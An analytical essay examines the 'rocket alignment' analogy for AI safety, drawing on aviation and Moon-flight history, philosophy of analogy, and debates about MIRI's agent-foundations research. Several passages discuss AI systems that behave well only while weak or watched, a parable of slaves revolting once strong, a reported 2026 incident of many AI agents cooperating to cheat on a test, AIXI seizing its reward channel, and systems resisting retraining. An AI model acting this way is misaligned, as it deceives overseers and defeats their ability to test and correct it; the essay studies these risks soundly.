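These proposals remove one of the two differences between the test and the real thing. The AI would be no smarter when it gained real options than when its developers tested it, so they would not have to predict how its mind changes as it grows. But it would still be facing a real opportunity for the first time. Having had the same brain when he ran the town would not make Bob any less dangerous as dictator. For Carlsmith's plan to work, the system must behave well even when it is able to misbehave. He believes this is possible for systems of moderate ability, partly because developers could limit the systems' options without removing them entirely. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown why good test results would be weak evidence that a system meets this condition, but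 not that meeting it is impossible.

### Learning from crashes

Aviation is a well-known example of course correction across an industry. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred. That is a halving roughly every seven and a half years.

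Barak cites aviation to show that AI will not become safe by itself, even though everyone involved wants safe systems. He doesn't think AI developers have 50 years, because AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships within a decade. Aviation safety also has a simple measure: whether the aircraft landed safely. A general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, and people haven't solved those problems in thousands of years.

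He nevertheless prefers correction to perfection in some respects. He thinks detecting harmful behaviour matters more than preventing it, and repeats a colleague's remark that an alarm protects a house better than a lock. Detection lets developers discover new dangers in use before they do large-scale damage. He also argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, comparing it to Kim Jong Un, a badly misaligned man with more than 50 nuclear bombs. If he is right, Mowshowitz's fourth claim is false and the first-try condition matters far less.

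However, Carlsmith's plan would be harder to carry out if Barak is right about timing. Barak doubts there will be a clear gap between when AI systems can do expert safety research and when powerful AI is widely used in high-stakes work. He expects capabilities to improve unevenly and many companies and countries to deploy systems at once. Developers who wanted to raise a system's intelligence, stop, and test it would have to do so while their competitors carried on.

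The economics blogger Nicholas Decker draws the opposite lesson from aviation. He says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, and engineers patch one problem after another. If metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators order inspections. Nobody works out in advance how to keep flying saucers from crashing, and if someone invents them, engineers will test and patch those too. He expects AI alignment to happen the same way.

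Scott Alexander answered him with a parable on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Nicholas falls into Hell, where thousands of slow, rather stupid demons put him to work on their paperwork. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then decide to make ten million copies of him and his friends, give them superhuman strength, and let them into the astral plane, the source of the demons' power.

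Nicholas asks several demons how they will control slaves who are stronger than they are. One says that beatings have worked so far and will keep working. A mighty duke says that he doesn't believe in armchair theorising, and that demons can learn to control stronger slaves only by interacting with them. Nicholas then asks an old scholar whether the slaves might obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong. The scholar hits him for thinking such a thing and concludes that the problem is solved.

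The demons make the mistake of assuming that a method that works on the weak will work on the strong, and of not testing this until a failure would be final. They make things worse by punishing Nicholas for his question, which teaches him to keep quiet and removes their only warning.

Whether AI developers are in the demons' position depends on whether their systems want things the way Nicholas wants to escape. An aeroplane doesn't want to crash, so each patch stays in place and the next fault is usually unrelated to the last. Alexander places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people. His main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents cooperated to cheat on a test.

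He also allows that training may sometimes work as people hope. If a parent punishes a child for stealing biscuits, the child might come to fear the parent, learn not to get caught, or eventually accept that stealing is wrong. Nobody knows in detail which of these effects standard training methods have on an AI. In all three cases the child stops stealing while the parent is in the room, so a developer who wants to know which effect training had must find a safe way to observe the system when it believes that nobody can stop it.

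## How real rockets reached the Moon

The real Moon flights are a better test of Beth's and Alfonso's positions than demons or aeroplanes are. Engineers had to launch a rocket, keep its engine from exploding and get it to the Moon, and the balance between theory and testing was different for each problem.

### Getting off the ground

Getting a rocket off the ground did not require a theory of motion. Chinese rocket makers worked only by trial and error, and soldiers were firing their gunpowder rockets by the thirteenth century, more than 400 years before Newton published his laws of motion in 1687.

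But gunpowder can't take anything to the Moon, and the reason comes from theory. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published what is now called the rocket equation:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. The formula comes from adding up many small pushes. Each bit of exhaust adds slightly more speed than the last, because the rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel. Beth's colleagues could not have derived the formula because they are stuck on adding up tiny vectors.

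The logarithm makes spaceflight hard. Gunpowder exhaust leaves a simple rocket at roughly 0.8 km/s. To reach the escape speed of 11.2 km/s, the full rocket would have to weigh about 1.2 million times as much as the empty one, so a rocket weighing 1 kg when empty would need some 1,200 tonnes of powder, even with no air resistance. A faster exhaust greatly reduces this ratio. By the figures in Oefelein and Yang's *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (1993), the F-1, which powered the first stage of Apollo's Saturn V, had an exhaust speed of about 2.6 km/s at sea level. That brings the ratio down to about 74, and engineers can then reach escape speed by building rockets in stages that drop their empty tanks. Tsiolkovsky saw that gunpowder was too weak and proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen.

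Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, got liquid fuel to work by trial and error. He began experimenting in 1921. According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *A Brief History of Rocketry* (2020), he had so much trouble developing a high-pressure pump that he used pressurised gas to force the fuel into the engine instead. In December 1925 an engine lifted its own weight on a test stand. The following March, after a few unsuccessful attempts, according to Nordling's *World's First Liquid-Fueled Rocket Launch*, a rocket flew for 2.5 seconds, rising 41 feet and landing 184 feet away. Clark University's *March 16, 1926* reproduces Goddard's photographs of the parts, but he changed their widths and thicknesses so often that he didn't photograph every version.

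A little more theory would have helped Robert Goddard. According to NASA, he put the engine above the tanks because he thought this would make the rocket more stable. It doesn't, because the thrust tilts along with the rocket.

### Keeping the engine from exploding

Chemists found usable propellants partly through dangerous trial and error. A LessWrong essay that extends the rocket analogy describes some of these trials. It was written partly from memory for Refine, a training programme in conceptual alignment research. In the 1920s and 1930s experimenters tried tetranitromethane, a liquid that supplies oxygen to the fuel and tended to explode and blow off fingers. Others tried monopropellants, single substances that contain both fuel and oxygen. The ones with enough energy to be useful also tended to explode at random, and engineers mostly abandoned them. Chemists could use theory to choose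 which substances to try, but they had to test them to find out which were safe to handle.

The designers of the F-1 engine struggled with combustion instability, in which pressure waves build up in the burning gas and sweep round the chamber, in the F-1 about 500 times a second. Oefelein and Yang report that in 20 of 44 early tests, between January 1959 and May 1960, the engine became unstable by itself, with pressure swings larger than the chamber's normal pressure. The waves burned the injector, the metal plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber. Similar pressure swings in a booster engine had already shaken apart the first Soviet rocket aimed at the Moon.

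Basic research on the problem had barely begun, so nobody could calculate a stable design. In October 1962, NASA and Rocketdyne, the engine's maker, started an all-out effort called Project First. Over four years, engineers ran about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development. They tried 14 patterns of spray holes and 15 layouts of baffles, metal dividers that stand out from the injector's face. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts 210 different injector designs. No injector without baffles ever calmed a disturbance, whatever its spray pattern. The version that flew had baffles forming 13 compartments, and most of its fuel burned further from the injector's face.

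An engine that had run smoothly a hundred times might still become unstable on the next run, so the engineers stopped waiting for instability to appear and set off a small bomb inside the chamber just after the engine reached full thrust. The charge held less than a gram of powder, but it briefly raised the pressure to roughly double its normal level. The engineers then timed how quickly the resulting pressure waves died away.

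This works because an engine burns in much the same way on a test stand as under a rocket. Yudkowsky and Soares object to tests on weak AI systems because a system may behave well only while it has no real power. That objection doesn't apply to engines. The bomb test is a good model for finding faults that a system has no reason to hide.

Theory contributed to the cure. Engineers studied sprays in a flat slice of the chamber, for example, and used a smaller engine to test ideas about the size of the fuel holes. But nobody could fully explain the cure when the engine took people to the Moon. In 1993, two decades after the last Apollo flight, Oefelein and Yang still considered the records of full-scale tests the largest and most reliable source of information for designers.

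### Arriving

Aiming at the Moon began with calculations. According to Drew Ex Machina's *The First Race to the Moon* (2018), early planners had to work out what kinds of mission were needed, what speeds they required and how long they would take. In April 1955 Radio Moscow described a plan for a radio-controlled vehicle on the Moon, more than three years before the first launch towards it.

NASA's *Beyond Earth* (2018) lists thirteen launches towards the Moon in 1958 and 1959, with the cause of each failure. Two succeeded.

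| Launch | Result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer 0 (US), August 1958 | A gearbox in the fuel pump failed and the rocket exploded | Hardware |
| Unnamed (USSR), September 1958 | Vibration broke up the rocket after 93 seconds | Hardware |
| Pioneer 1 (US), October 1958 | A faulty speed reading stopped an engine 10 seconds early; the craft fell back from 114,750 km | Hardware |
| Unnamed (USSR), October 1958 | The same vibration destroyed the rocket | Hardware |
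| Pioneer 2 (US), November 1958 | A broken wire kept the third stage from firing | Hardware |
| Unnamed (USSR), December 1958 | A pump seal failed in vacuum and the engine lost power | Hardware |
| Pioneer 3 (US), December 1958 | The first stage ran out of propellant 4 seconds early; the craft fell back from 102,322 km | Hardware |
| Luna 1 (USSR), January 1959 | An engine fired too long and the craft missed by about 6,400 km | Aim |
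| Pioneer 4 (US), March 1959 | An engine stopped late; the craft passed at 60,000 km instead of 32,000 km | Aim |
| Unnamed (USSR), June 1959 | A gyroscope failed and controllers destroyed the rocket | Hardware |
| Luna 2 (USSR), September 1959 | Hit the Moon | None |
| Luna 3 (USSR), October 1959 | Photographed the far side | None |
| Unnamed (US), November 1959 | The nose cover broke away and the top of the rocket came apart | Hardware |

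Nine of the eleven failures came from broken or badly designed hardware. The other two came from bad aim, but neither team had miscalculated where to go. The Soviet engineers knew that Luna 1's rocket could not time its own engine cutoff accurately enough to hit the Moon, so they gave the job to a radio system on the ground, as RussianSpaceWeb's *Luna-1* describes. Somebody set up one of the system's antennas two degrees off, and the second stage ran until it had used up one of its propellants. RussianSpaceWeb puts the probe's extra speed at 42 m/s and NASA puts it at 175 m/s, and estimates of the miss range from 5,000 to 7,500 km. In either case, the probe crossed the Moon's path before the Moon got there.

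Pioneer 4 passed slightly farther from the Moon than a craft following the moonrise rule would have, so knowing the theory didn't guarantee a better result. But a pilot who relies on that rule has no way to turn a near miss into a hit. Luna 2 had no engine of its own, so hitting the Moon depended on its speed and direction when its rocket shut down. According to EBSCO, it struck 435 km from the centre of the Moon's visible face, about a minute and a half later than scheduled.

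The reader who took hope from Apollo also argued that a craft had reached the Moon's surface on the second attempt, without extensive trial and error. But Luna 2 was the sixth Soviet attempt to hit the Moon and the eleventh launch towards it by any country. The mistake probably comes from the names. The Soviet Union announced its first probe to escape the Earth as a "Space Rocket", which became Luna 1 only in 1963, and its earlier failed launches never got a number.

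Beth's test is a soft landing, and the record for soft landings is worse. The first nine Soviet attempts, between January 1963 and June 1965, all failed. Several failures started in the same control unit, which engineers redesigned after the sixth attempt. Luna 9 finally landed safely in February 1966.

Engineers could calculate a Moon probe's required speed and direction without test launches, so the trial and error went into building machines that could follow the plan.

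### Six Rangers and a reversed sign

The first six probes in NASA's next series, Ranger, all failed. The first two were engineering tests meant for long orbits reaching far into space, but their upper stages failed to fire properly and left them close to the Earth. Ranger 4's master clock failed, and the craft drifted without corrections until it hit the far side of the Moon in April 1962. It was the first American craft to reach the surface, but sent back no pictures. Ranger 5 lost power and passed the Moon at 724 km. Ranger 6 hit the Moon on schedule in February 1964, but its cameras had short-circuited during launch.

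Only Ranger 3 went badly off course, and its engineers might have expected to correct that in flight. To make a mid-course correction, ground stations first track the craft by radio. Engineers calculate its path from the tracking data, use the law of gravity to predict where it will pass the Moon, and work out the change in speed and direction needed to reach the target. They then command the craft to turn by a set angle and fire a small motor for a set time.

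In January 1962 Ranger 3's launch rocket lost its radio guidance and sent the craft off too fast. Hall (1971) writes in *Project Ranger* that the error was already too big for the craft's small motor to correct. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which ran the project, went ahead with the manoeuvre anyway to test the system. Tracking showed that the change in velocity was a mirror image of the intended one, because the computers on the ground and on the spacecraft used opposite signs for the same command. Tests before the flight had checked the size and electrical polarity of the commands but not their meaning. The engineers found the fault within about 40 hours and sent the next command with its signs reversed. The craft started to turn correctly, but then its computer failed. Ranger 3 missed the Moon by 36,793 km.

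Soviet engineers also lost a craft through a faulty correction. In June 1965, someone sent Luna 6 a mistaken command that stopped its timer from shutting down the engine, which fired until the fuel ran out. In both cases, the people on the ground knew what correction the craft needed, and the error arose in carrying it out.

Ranger 7 succeeded in July 1964, after what NASA counts as 13 consecutive American failures. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Ranger VII* (1964) reports that the launch had put the craft on a path to hit the far side of the Moon, from which no radio signal could have reached the Earth. The engineers used about half of the motor's capacity to correct the course, and about 85 per cent of the change in speed went into altering the time of arrival. Ranger 7 hit the surface 19 seconds late and about 13 km from its target, after sending back more than 4,300 pictures.

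Ranger 7 was already going to hit the Moon before its course correction, so a pilot steering by sight, as Alfonso imagines, would have seen nothing wrong and would hardly have thought of changing its arrival time. The correction depended on the motor, the tracking stations, the theory and a nearly accurate launch. Ranger 3's launch error was too large for its motor to correct.

### The list nobody could have written

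The Refine essay accepts that Newton's mechanics was necessary for reaching the Moon, but uses the history of fuels and materials to argue that many other problems were at least as hard, including propellants, heat-resistant materials and communications. The F-1 tests support this argument, but the essay's main example of materials does not, because the heat-resistant tiles and carbon panels it describes were used on the Space Shuttle, which never went to the Moon.

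The essay then considers what people at different dates could have known about getting to the Moon. In the 1930s they had much of the underlying science, though nobody had worked out in detail how to fly there or what fuel to use. Someone in 1800 might have guessed that better chemistry, metals and orbital mechanics would help, but couldn't have been much more precise. The author says it would have been a mistake to scold people for trying to isolate and freeze new chemicals because they weren't working directly on reaching the Moon. In 1400 the task was hopeless. People might have studied cannons, but they lacked the mathematics, physics and chemistry, and they first had to invent systematic science. The author concludes that researchers should work on alignment theory, practical engineering and the study of neural networks at the same time, and build a more powerful kind of science if the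 existing kind is inadequate.

Readers found the essay hard to apply. One didn't know which parts of the rocket corresponded to which parts of alignment, or why anyone should expect the two problems to be similar. Another asked whether the components stood for anything specific or only showed that a rocket needs components. A third was confused at first, then decided the point was that a project needs a lot of specific engineering as well as general principles.

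The complaint is fair, because the essay's advice depends on whether AI researchers today are in the position of rocket builders in 1400, 1800 or 1930, and the essay leaves that open. In 1930 it made sense to build and test engines, but in 1400 nobody could have written a useful list of research topics, and a group that chose a topic would probably have chosen badly.

The real history also differs from the dialogue, in which Beth's world has rockets but no theory of motion. That theory was the one part of the list that people largely had in 1800. Newton had published it 272 years before Luna 2, so the engineers who aimed at the Moon always had it. They could not have hit a chosen place at a chosen time without it, and they learned much of the rest of what they needed by failing. This history supports Beth's claim that aiming needs a theory, but it can't show whether her neighbours would find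 one sooner by studying cannonballs or by launching rockets and recording where they went.

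## Whether the analogy assumes its conclusion

Engineers needed a theory of motion to hit the Moon, but that is a reason to develop a theory of agents only if alignment is in a similar position. Several critics complain that the dialogue begs the question by taking this similarity for granted. An argument begs the question when its premises assume its conclusion, as when someone argues that a witness is honest because the witness says so.

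### The argument in three steps

Readers usually take something like this argument from the dialogue:

1. If a field lacks a basic theory that its goal requires, its researchers should work on that theory.
2. Alignment lacks a basic theory that its goal requires.
3. So alignment researchers should work on that theory.

The argument is circular only if someone who doubts its conclusion has no independent reason to accept its premises. The fact that its conclusion follows from its premises doesn't make it circular, since that is true of every valid argument.

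The dialogue illustrates premise 1 well. Nobody in Beth's world can aim a rocket without calculus and a law of gravity, so it makes sense to pay a few people to look for them. One LessWrong reader disputed even this and sided with the spaceplane designers. The reader would keep launching and, if aiming straight at the Moon failed, gather mathematicians to work out a rough model before the next launch. A defender of the dialogue replied that basic research doesn't work like that.

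History mostly supports the defender. Kepler published his first ellipse in 1609, and Newton explained it 78 years later. But Newton had no spacecraft, while engineers in Beth's world could measure the pull of gravity directly by timing how much a coasting ship slowed at each height. They would probably need far less than 78 years, though more than the time between two launches.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, an essay written for the Refine programme, adds that even Newton's mechanics left a lot to do. The study of spacecraft orbits only really developed from the 1930s, starting with the work of the astronomer Samuel Herrick. So premise 1 supports including theory in a field's work more strongly than it supports putting theory first.

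Premise 2 combines two claims, and people disagree mainly about the second. The first is that alignment lacks a good theory of how limited reasoners inside the world should think. Few dispute this, and even Daniel Dewey, who doubted that MIRI's research would help much, agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfactory. The second is that people can't align a powerful AI without such a theory. Readers already accept the corresponding claim about rockets, because they learned at school that gravity bends a rocket's path. The dialogue gives them no comparable evidence about AI.

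Soares is more direct, writing in the essay MIRI published that the understanding of alignment is "still at the 'what is calculus?' stage". He also gives reasons unrelated to rockets, such as that the best theories of rational agents assume logical omniscience. His reasons are good evidence that a theory is missing, but weaker evidence that alignment can't succeed without it.

### A sceptic whom readers know to be wrong

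Alfonso looks foolish largely because readers know more physics than he does. He says the Sun has been steadily circling the Earth for a long time. He also says Venus usually moves one way across the sky but sometimes reverses, and he takes this as a sign that the heavens are too messy to calculate. Readers know that Venus only seems to reverse because we watch it from a moving planet.

In Alfonso's world, his opinions are fairly reasonable. Steering as you go has worked for every aircraft he knows of, and Beth can't name a rocket that aimed at the Moon and missed. She does have some evidence, including her simplified calculations and the fact that nobody can explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. An impartial judge there might well fund her institute, but wouldn't think Alfonso was foolish to doubt it.

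The reader who reviewed the dialogue in January 2020 thought the analogy was elegant and mostly sound, but that it hid important parts of the alignment problem, including the consequences of failure, and had unintentionally "stacked the deck" in MIRI's favour. For example, Beth makes several scientific claims in passing that readers already know to be true, such as that conditions may be calmer higher up. The reviewer suspected that people sceptical of MIRI would find this smug. The reviewer also found it hard to tell how much weight to give any statement in a world that can plot the path of a cannonball but has no calculus. This makes it hard to judge which speaker is reasoning better, because that depends on the evidence each one has.

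The reviewer sketched a fairer story, in which the engineers would also be very unsure what is out in space and wouldn't know exactly what the Moon is. Beth's research would then address only part of the problem, and readers would have less reason to side with her. The reviewer admitted that this version would be much harder to follow.

The reader who came away from the dialogue less convinced of MIRI's research was right to doubt that an analogy is strong evidence. In Bayesian terms, an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Yudkowsky could have written the same story whether or not alignment needs a new theory, so reading it should barely change anyone's estimate. It might even lower the estimate of a reader who expected a direct argument. The reader didn't hold this against the dialogue, because no one should expect in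 advance that a text will move them in a particular direction, since anyone who knew they would end up more convinced should be more convinced already.

Other readers disliked the way Beth argues. One was very annoyed that she kept saying "not really" without explaining the physics. Someone asked whether this reader had understood that Beth doesn't know the physics. The reader hadn't fully understood this, but still thought Yudkowsky was avoiding the point because the analogy is bad, since people can test and simulate rocket flights much more easily, and with less risk, than a superintelligence. That difference is real, but it supports Beth's argument more than Alfonso's, because people need a theory more when they can't test something safely.

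The complaint that Beth is evasive is partly fair. She can't explain orbits, but she cites her group's simplified calculations as evidence against pointing the nose at the Moon without showing any of them. When Alfonso suggests aiming ahead of the Moon, she says her group considered the idea early on and is pretty sure it fails, but she doesn't say why. Her own objections don't meet the standard of detail she sets for him.

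### A way the world could be

The defender who replied to the reader siding with the spaceplane designers gave the fullest answer to these criticisms. According to the defender, Yudkowsky was only trying to state how well he thinks people understand alignment and how well they will need to understand it, and he used rockets because readers already understand them. The defender said the story describes a concrete "way the world could be" and doesn't argue that AI really is in the same state. Once people have that possibility in mind, the defender argued, they should look for evidence of whether they live in such a world.

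The reader had explained their choice of side with "Perhaps it's because it's what I know." The defender saw this as a warning sign, because someone who would skip calculus even in a story where it is necessary would probably skip it anywhere, and so wouldn't notice if a real field were missing something equally important.

This answers that explanation well, but the reader also had reasons that concerned AI. They argued that AI researchers already have a basic framework, in which a system receives an input, produces an output and gets a reward, and researchers try to increase that reward. They thought people could gradually extend the framework from tasks with immediate feedback to more abstract ones. If they are right, alignment doesn't lack a theory it needs. I don't find the argument convincing as it stands, because a reward only specifies what training scores, and Soares worries that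 a system can score well while acquiring a different goal. But the argument is about AI, so evidence about AI can count for or against it.

The reader also doubted that anyone could build a very powerful AI without understanding it. Nobody made a fission bomb by slamming radioactive rocks together, they said; it took an army of people and millions of deliberate steps. The defender replied that building a system that is very good at science is a much less constrained task than building one that also solves only the problems people want solved. Brute force might be enough for the easier task but not the harder one. This exchange didn't depend on the rocket story, and it came closer to the real disagreement than anything Alfonso and Beth say to each other.

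The defender concedes a lot, because if Yudkowsky was only describing a possibility, the dialogue is no reason to believe that alignment needs agent foundations. The dialogue also doesn't show how much work remains. One commenter explained that it was mainly about the kind of difficulty, and that even its characters would struggle to tell whether they were 4 years or 20 years from solving logical undiscreteness.

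But some readers did take the dialogue as information about the real world. One found it very frightening because they hadn't grasped how far people were from a solution, and asked if the field really had to "invent Calculus" first or if that was hyperbole. Their reading is understandable, since the character who speaks for MIRI puts the chance of success at roughly 0 per cent.

The analogy still answers Alfonso's objection that the institute's mathematics has no connection with real vehicles. Critics of MIRI made the same objection about AI, since nobody expects a real system to act only on formal proofs. The objection assumes that studying an object nobody will build can never help people who build something else, and Newton's cannonball is a real counterexample. A critic of MIRI's research therefore needs a more specific complaint, such as the claim that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for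 an agent that reasons with probabilities.

One reader said they learned this from the dialogue. They had assumed that MIRI was working on faults it expected in future systems. When that seemed wrong, they had no other explanation for the research until the dialogue presented the puzzles as places where people are confused and need better concepts. However, the counterexample can't show that MIRI chose the right puzzles, because many idealised problems have never helped anyone build anything.

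### Which similarities count

Philosophers of science have tests for arguments by analogy. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse distinguishes the similarities between two things from the causal relations among each one's features. A good argument by analogy relies on shared features that, in the familiar case, are causally connected to the feature being inferred. It fails if the two cases differ in a causally relevant feature.

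Paul Bartha sets out similar requirements in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the feature being inferred, and the new case must have no critical difference that would break this connection. An argument that meets both requirements is plausible enough to take seriously, though its conclusion may still be improbable.

Benjamin Franklin successfully reasoned by analogy about lightning. In 1749 he noted that lightning and electric sparks both give light, follow crooked paths, travel through metal and make a crack. He knew that pointed metal attracts electricity and wondered whether it would also attract lightning. His note ends, "Let the experiment be made." Three years later, experimenters in France drew sparks from a pointed iron rod under a storm cloud.

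Many of the similarities in the rocket story would not have interested Franklin. The newspaper stories about evil spirits, the discredited older approach and the institute with the initials MIRI help readers recognise the AI debate, but they have nothing to do with why rocketry needs a theory. Fewer features of the story bear on that question, and it isn't clear that alignment shares them.

| Why aiming at the Moon takes a theory | Whether the same holds for alignment |
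|---|---|
| Conditions in space differ from those in which pilots have experience | Probably, for systems far more capable than any that people have tested |
| Small errors early in the flight grow into large misses | Disputed; Russell argues that leaving one variable out of a goal can be enough for disaster |
| A pilot has little fuel for corrections | False while developers can retrain a system; possibly true of one that resists |
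| One short law covers the cannonball, the ship and the Moon | Unknown |

By Hesse's test, the third row damages the analogy most. If developers can always retrain a system that goes wrong, the two cases differ in one of the features that make a theory necessary. If at some point they can't, the analogy is much stronger. The fourth row matters because looking for a compact theory makes little sense if none exists. By Bartha's standard, the analogy gives a reason to investigate, which is roughly what the defender claimed.

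The analogy also has a weakness that Franklin's argument didn't have. Franklin could study sparks on his own table, but no civilisation has ever flown in space without a theory of motion, so nobody knows how one would do. Alfonso's supporters could choose a real case instead. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. A dialogue set in 1710, in which a theorist warns an engineer that nobody understands heat, would make the theorist look foolish for the same reason that Yudkowsky's makes Alfonso look foolish, which is that readers know what happened next.

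### Beth studies the aether

Soares gives the aether, an invisible substance once thought to fill space, as an example of a fruitless topic that early rocket theorists might have chosen. This suggests testing the dialogue by keeping Beth's answers but giving her the wrong theory.

In 1644 René Descartes proposed that whirlpools of fine, invisible matter carry the planets round the Sun. Suppose Beth's institute believes something similar carries the Moon round the Earth. Alfonso finds her colleagues calculating how water moves around a spinning ball and asks what this has to do with spaceplanes. Beth can reply, as she does in the original, that he expects too direct a connection between today's mathematics and tomorrow's rockets. She can add that her colleagues are trying to become less confused by working on a well-defined question that probably has an answer, and that nobody expects to fly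 a rocket through water.

Newton argued in the *Principia* that if a whirlpool carried the planets round the Sun, the time each took to go round would grow with the square of its distance from the centre. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so it would take about 27 years, but it actually takes about 12.

A researcher on a dead end could give most of the same replies as Beth. To tell the two apart, Alfonso would have to ask for results he could check, such as the length of Jupiter's year, and Beth offers none in the dialogue.

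Beth's main argument for the cannonball problem is that anyone who could plan a soft landing would find it easy. This argument is stronger because it holds whichever theory of motion turns out to be right. A theory that covers flights to the Moon should also cover a ball circling the Earth. Beth would also need to add up the tiny vectors under almost any law of motion, but the whirlpool problem matters only if there are whirlpools.

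The same distinction applies to MIRI's problems. The diamond-making computer resembles the cannonball, because Soares specifies a result and leaves the method open. The general question of how a system can pass its goals on to a successor also resembles the cannonball. The version of that question in which agents act only on formal proofs is closer to the whirlpool, because its difficulty depends on an assumption about how the agents work. If real systems don't work that way, a solution might reveal little about them.

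This raises the question of how researchers would discover that they were on a dead end. In August 2025 Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, described the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Scientists confirm a theory by checking its predictions, he explains in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), while mathematicians can start from any axioms, whether or not they match reality. He finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his own work. A critic replied that someone in this position has "precisely zero means" of finding out that their theories don't suit the question, however rigorous the proofs.

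The critic exaggerates, since people have found serious flaws in formal models by thought alone. For example, they saw that AIXI would try to seize its reward channel without having to run it. But that kind of criticism can only show that a model behaves badly, not that real systems behave like the model. Showing that takes evidence, just as Newton needed the astronomers' measurements to show that the planets don't move like a whirlpool.

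MIRI could also have been right about what was missing and still have done its work too late to help. Another LessWrong commenter compared most agent foundations research to mathematicians playing around, which is healthy and eventually leads towards calculus, but takes a very long time.

### Throwability

In June 2026, Fernand0 parodied the rocket analogy in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a series of LessWrong posts. In the parody, an asteroid appears in the skies over England in 1666. Scholars do "interpretability research" on cannonballs, stones dropped from towers and balls rolling down slopes. A man named Isaac objects that they need a general understanding of Throwability, from which they could work out what to throw at the asteroid.

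Fernand0 concludes that this is a bad analogy for agent foundations. Isaac has no real reason to object to people studying cannonballs, because more data about cannonballs can only help him. The laws of Throwability are important only because physical objects obey them, and Isaac could find them only by observing those objects, since the laws are mathematically no more special than countless other possible ones. If alignment were like this, it would be baffling for anyone to insist on abstract theory and show little interest in existing systems. Fernand0 still thinks the original comparison works for other purposes, because a Moon shot and a superintelligence both have to succeed the first time, with every critical part working.

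Fernand0 prefers a second story, in which Isaac has a vague idea of "fluxions", Newton's own word for rates of change. He has noticed something similar in cooling coffee and swinging pendulums, and he fears that some fluxions will be dangerous to England. Coffee becomes a profitable business and attracts researchers. Isaac won't join them, because coffee may be a small, unrepresentative part of the subject. If he had more time, he wouldn't mind studying one kind of fluxion after another, but he thinks the danger is close, so he bets on a general theory, knowing he will probably fail.

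Unlike Yudkowsky, Fernand0 leaves it open whether the theorist is right. The danger is real in only some versions of the world, and the word "fluxions" may refer to differential equations, to nothing, or to things that have no general theory. This avoids building the conclusion into the analogy, and it more accurately depicts researchers who don't yet know whether their subject exists.

But Fernand0 goes too far in also concluding that it would be meaningless in every one of these worlds to ask Isaac to base his theory more on coffee. Coffee cools at a rate that depends on how hot it is, and a pendulum's acceleration depends on how far it has swung. Someone who studied both carefully would have a good chance of noticing what they share, or of finding that they share nothing. Studying pendulums could also have corrected Isaac's belief that they move faster at the edges of their arc. A pendulum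 stops there for an instant and is fastest at the bottom.

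## How supporters and critics have used the analogy since 2018

By the time Fernand0 parodied the analogy in June 2026, MIRI had given up most of the research that the dialogue defends. Some people who still compared AI to a Moon rocket were now arguing that nobody should launch one.

### The vote on LessWrong

The dialogue came second in LessWrong's first annual review, in which members voted on posts from 2018. Of 430 eligible members, 59 voted on 75 posts. Each had 500 points to allocate, and each extra unit of support for a post took more points than the last. *Embedded Agents*, the opening part of Demski and Garrabrant's series on agents inside their own world, won with a score of 209. The dialogue scored 183, and the third post scored 133. Both of the top two posts explained what MIRI's mathematicians were doing. The organisers thought that two or three voters could easily have moved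 a post ten places in the middle of the list, but that the very top was fairly secure.

The people who nominated the dialogue mostly praised it as an explanation. One wrote that it gave a reason to think agent foundations research is important, "which was always unclear to me". Another said it had helped them understand deconfusion by linking it to a different hard technical problem. Their comments were short, and one member asked for reviews from the dialogue's intended readers, people who hadn't understood MIRI's problem or hadn't believed in it.

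These few voters belonged to a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Their votes are good evidence that he had made MIRI understandable to people already willing to listen, but hardly any evidence about AI. The same ballot included "Realism about rationality", in which the researcher Richard Ngo doubts that intelligence has simple laws, as momentum does. It tied for 55th place with 25 points, after one voter used 465 of their 500 points against it.

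### Recruiting for research that nobody could read

Seven weeks after the dialogue appeared, MIRI cited it twice in the strategy update in which Soares defined deconfusion. The first citation concerns Alfonso's complaint that the institute's mathematics would never be part of a real vehicle. Soares agreed that solving the puzzles wouldn't directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. He wanted to clarify ideas such as "alignment" itself so that later developers could see the problem clearly. In the second citation, after admitting that he couldn't yet name the alignment problem precisely, he offered the rocket story as another way of pointing at it.

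The update was also an appeal for staff and money. Rob Bensinger (2018) linked to it on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. A moderator there said that hiring pitches and requests for donations didn't belong on the front page, but that the post had enough theory to stay.

In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research alongside agent foundations. It was looking for software engineers for this work, whereas everyone at Beth's institute in the dialogue seems to be a mathematician. MIRI's researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical logic. They hoped to find a replacement for gradient descent that would be transparent from the start, so that people could see what a system was optimising and direct it. Soares warned that the new methods weren't going to sort cat pictures any time soon. He also thought that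 anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work.

The dialogue could persuade an engineer that basic research is sometimes worth doing before it has a use. It couldn't help the engineer judge MIRI's research, most of which MIRI had decided not to publish. Soares gave several reasons for the decision. An insight that helps people align an AI may also help them build a more powerful one. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas they hadn't yet shown to be harmless, and they reported thinking more freely in private. They also worked better when they weren't imagining how their ideas would look to outsiders.

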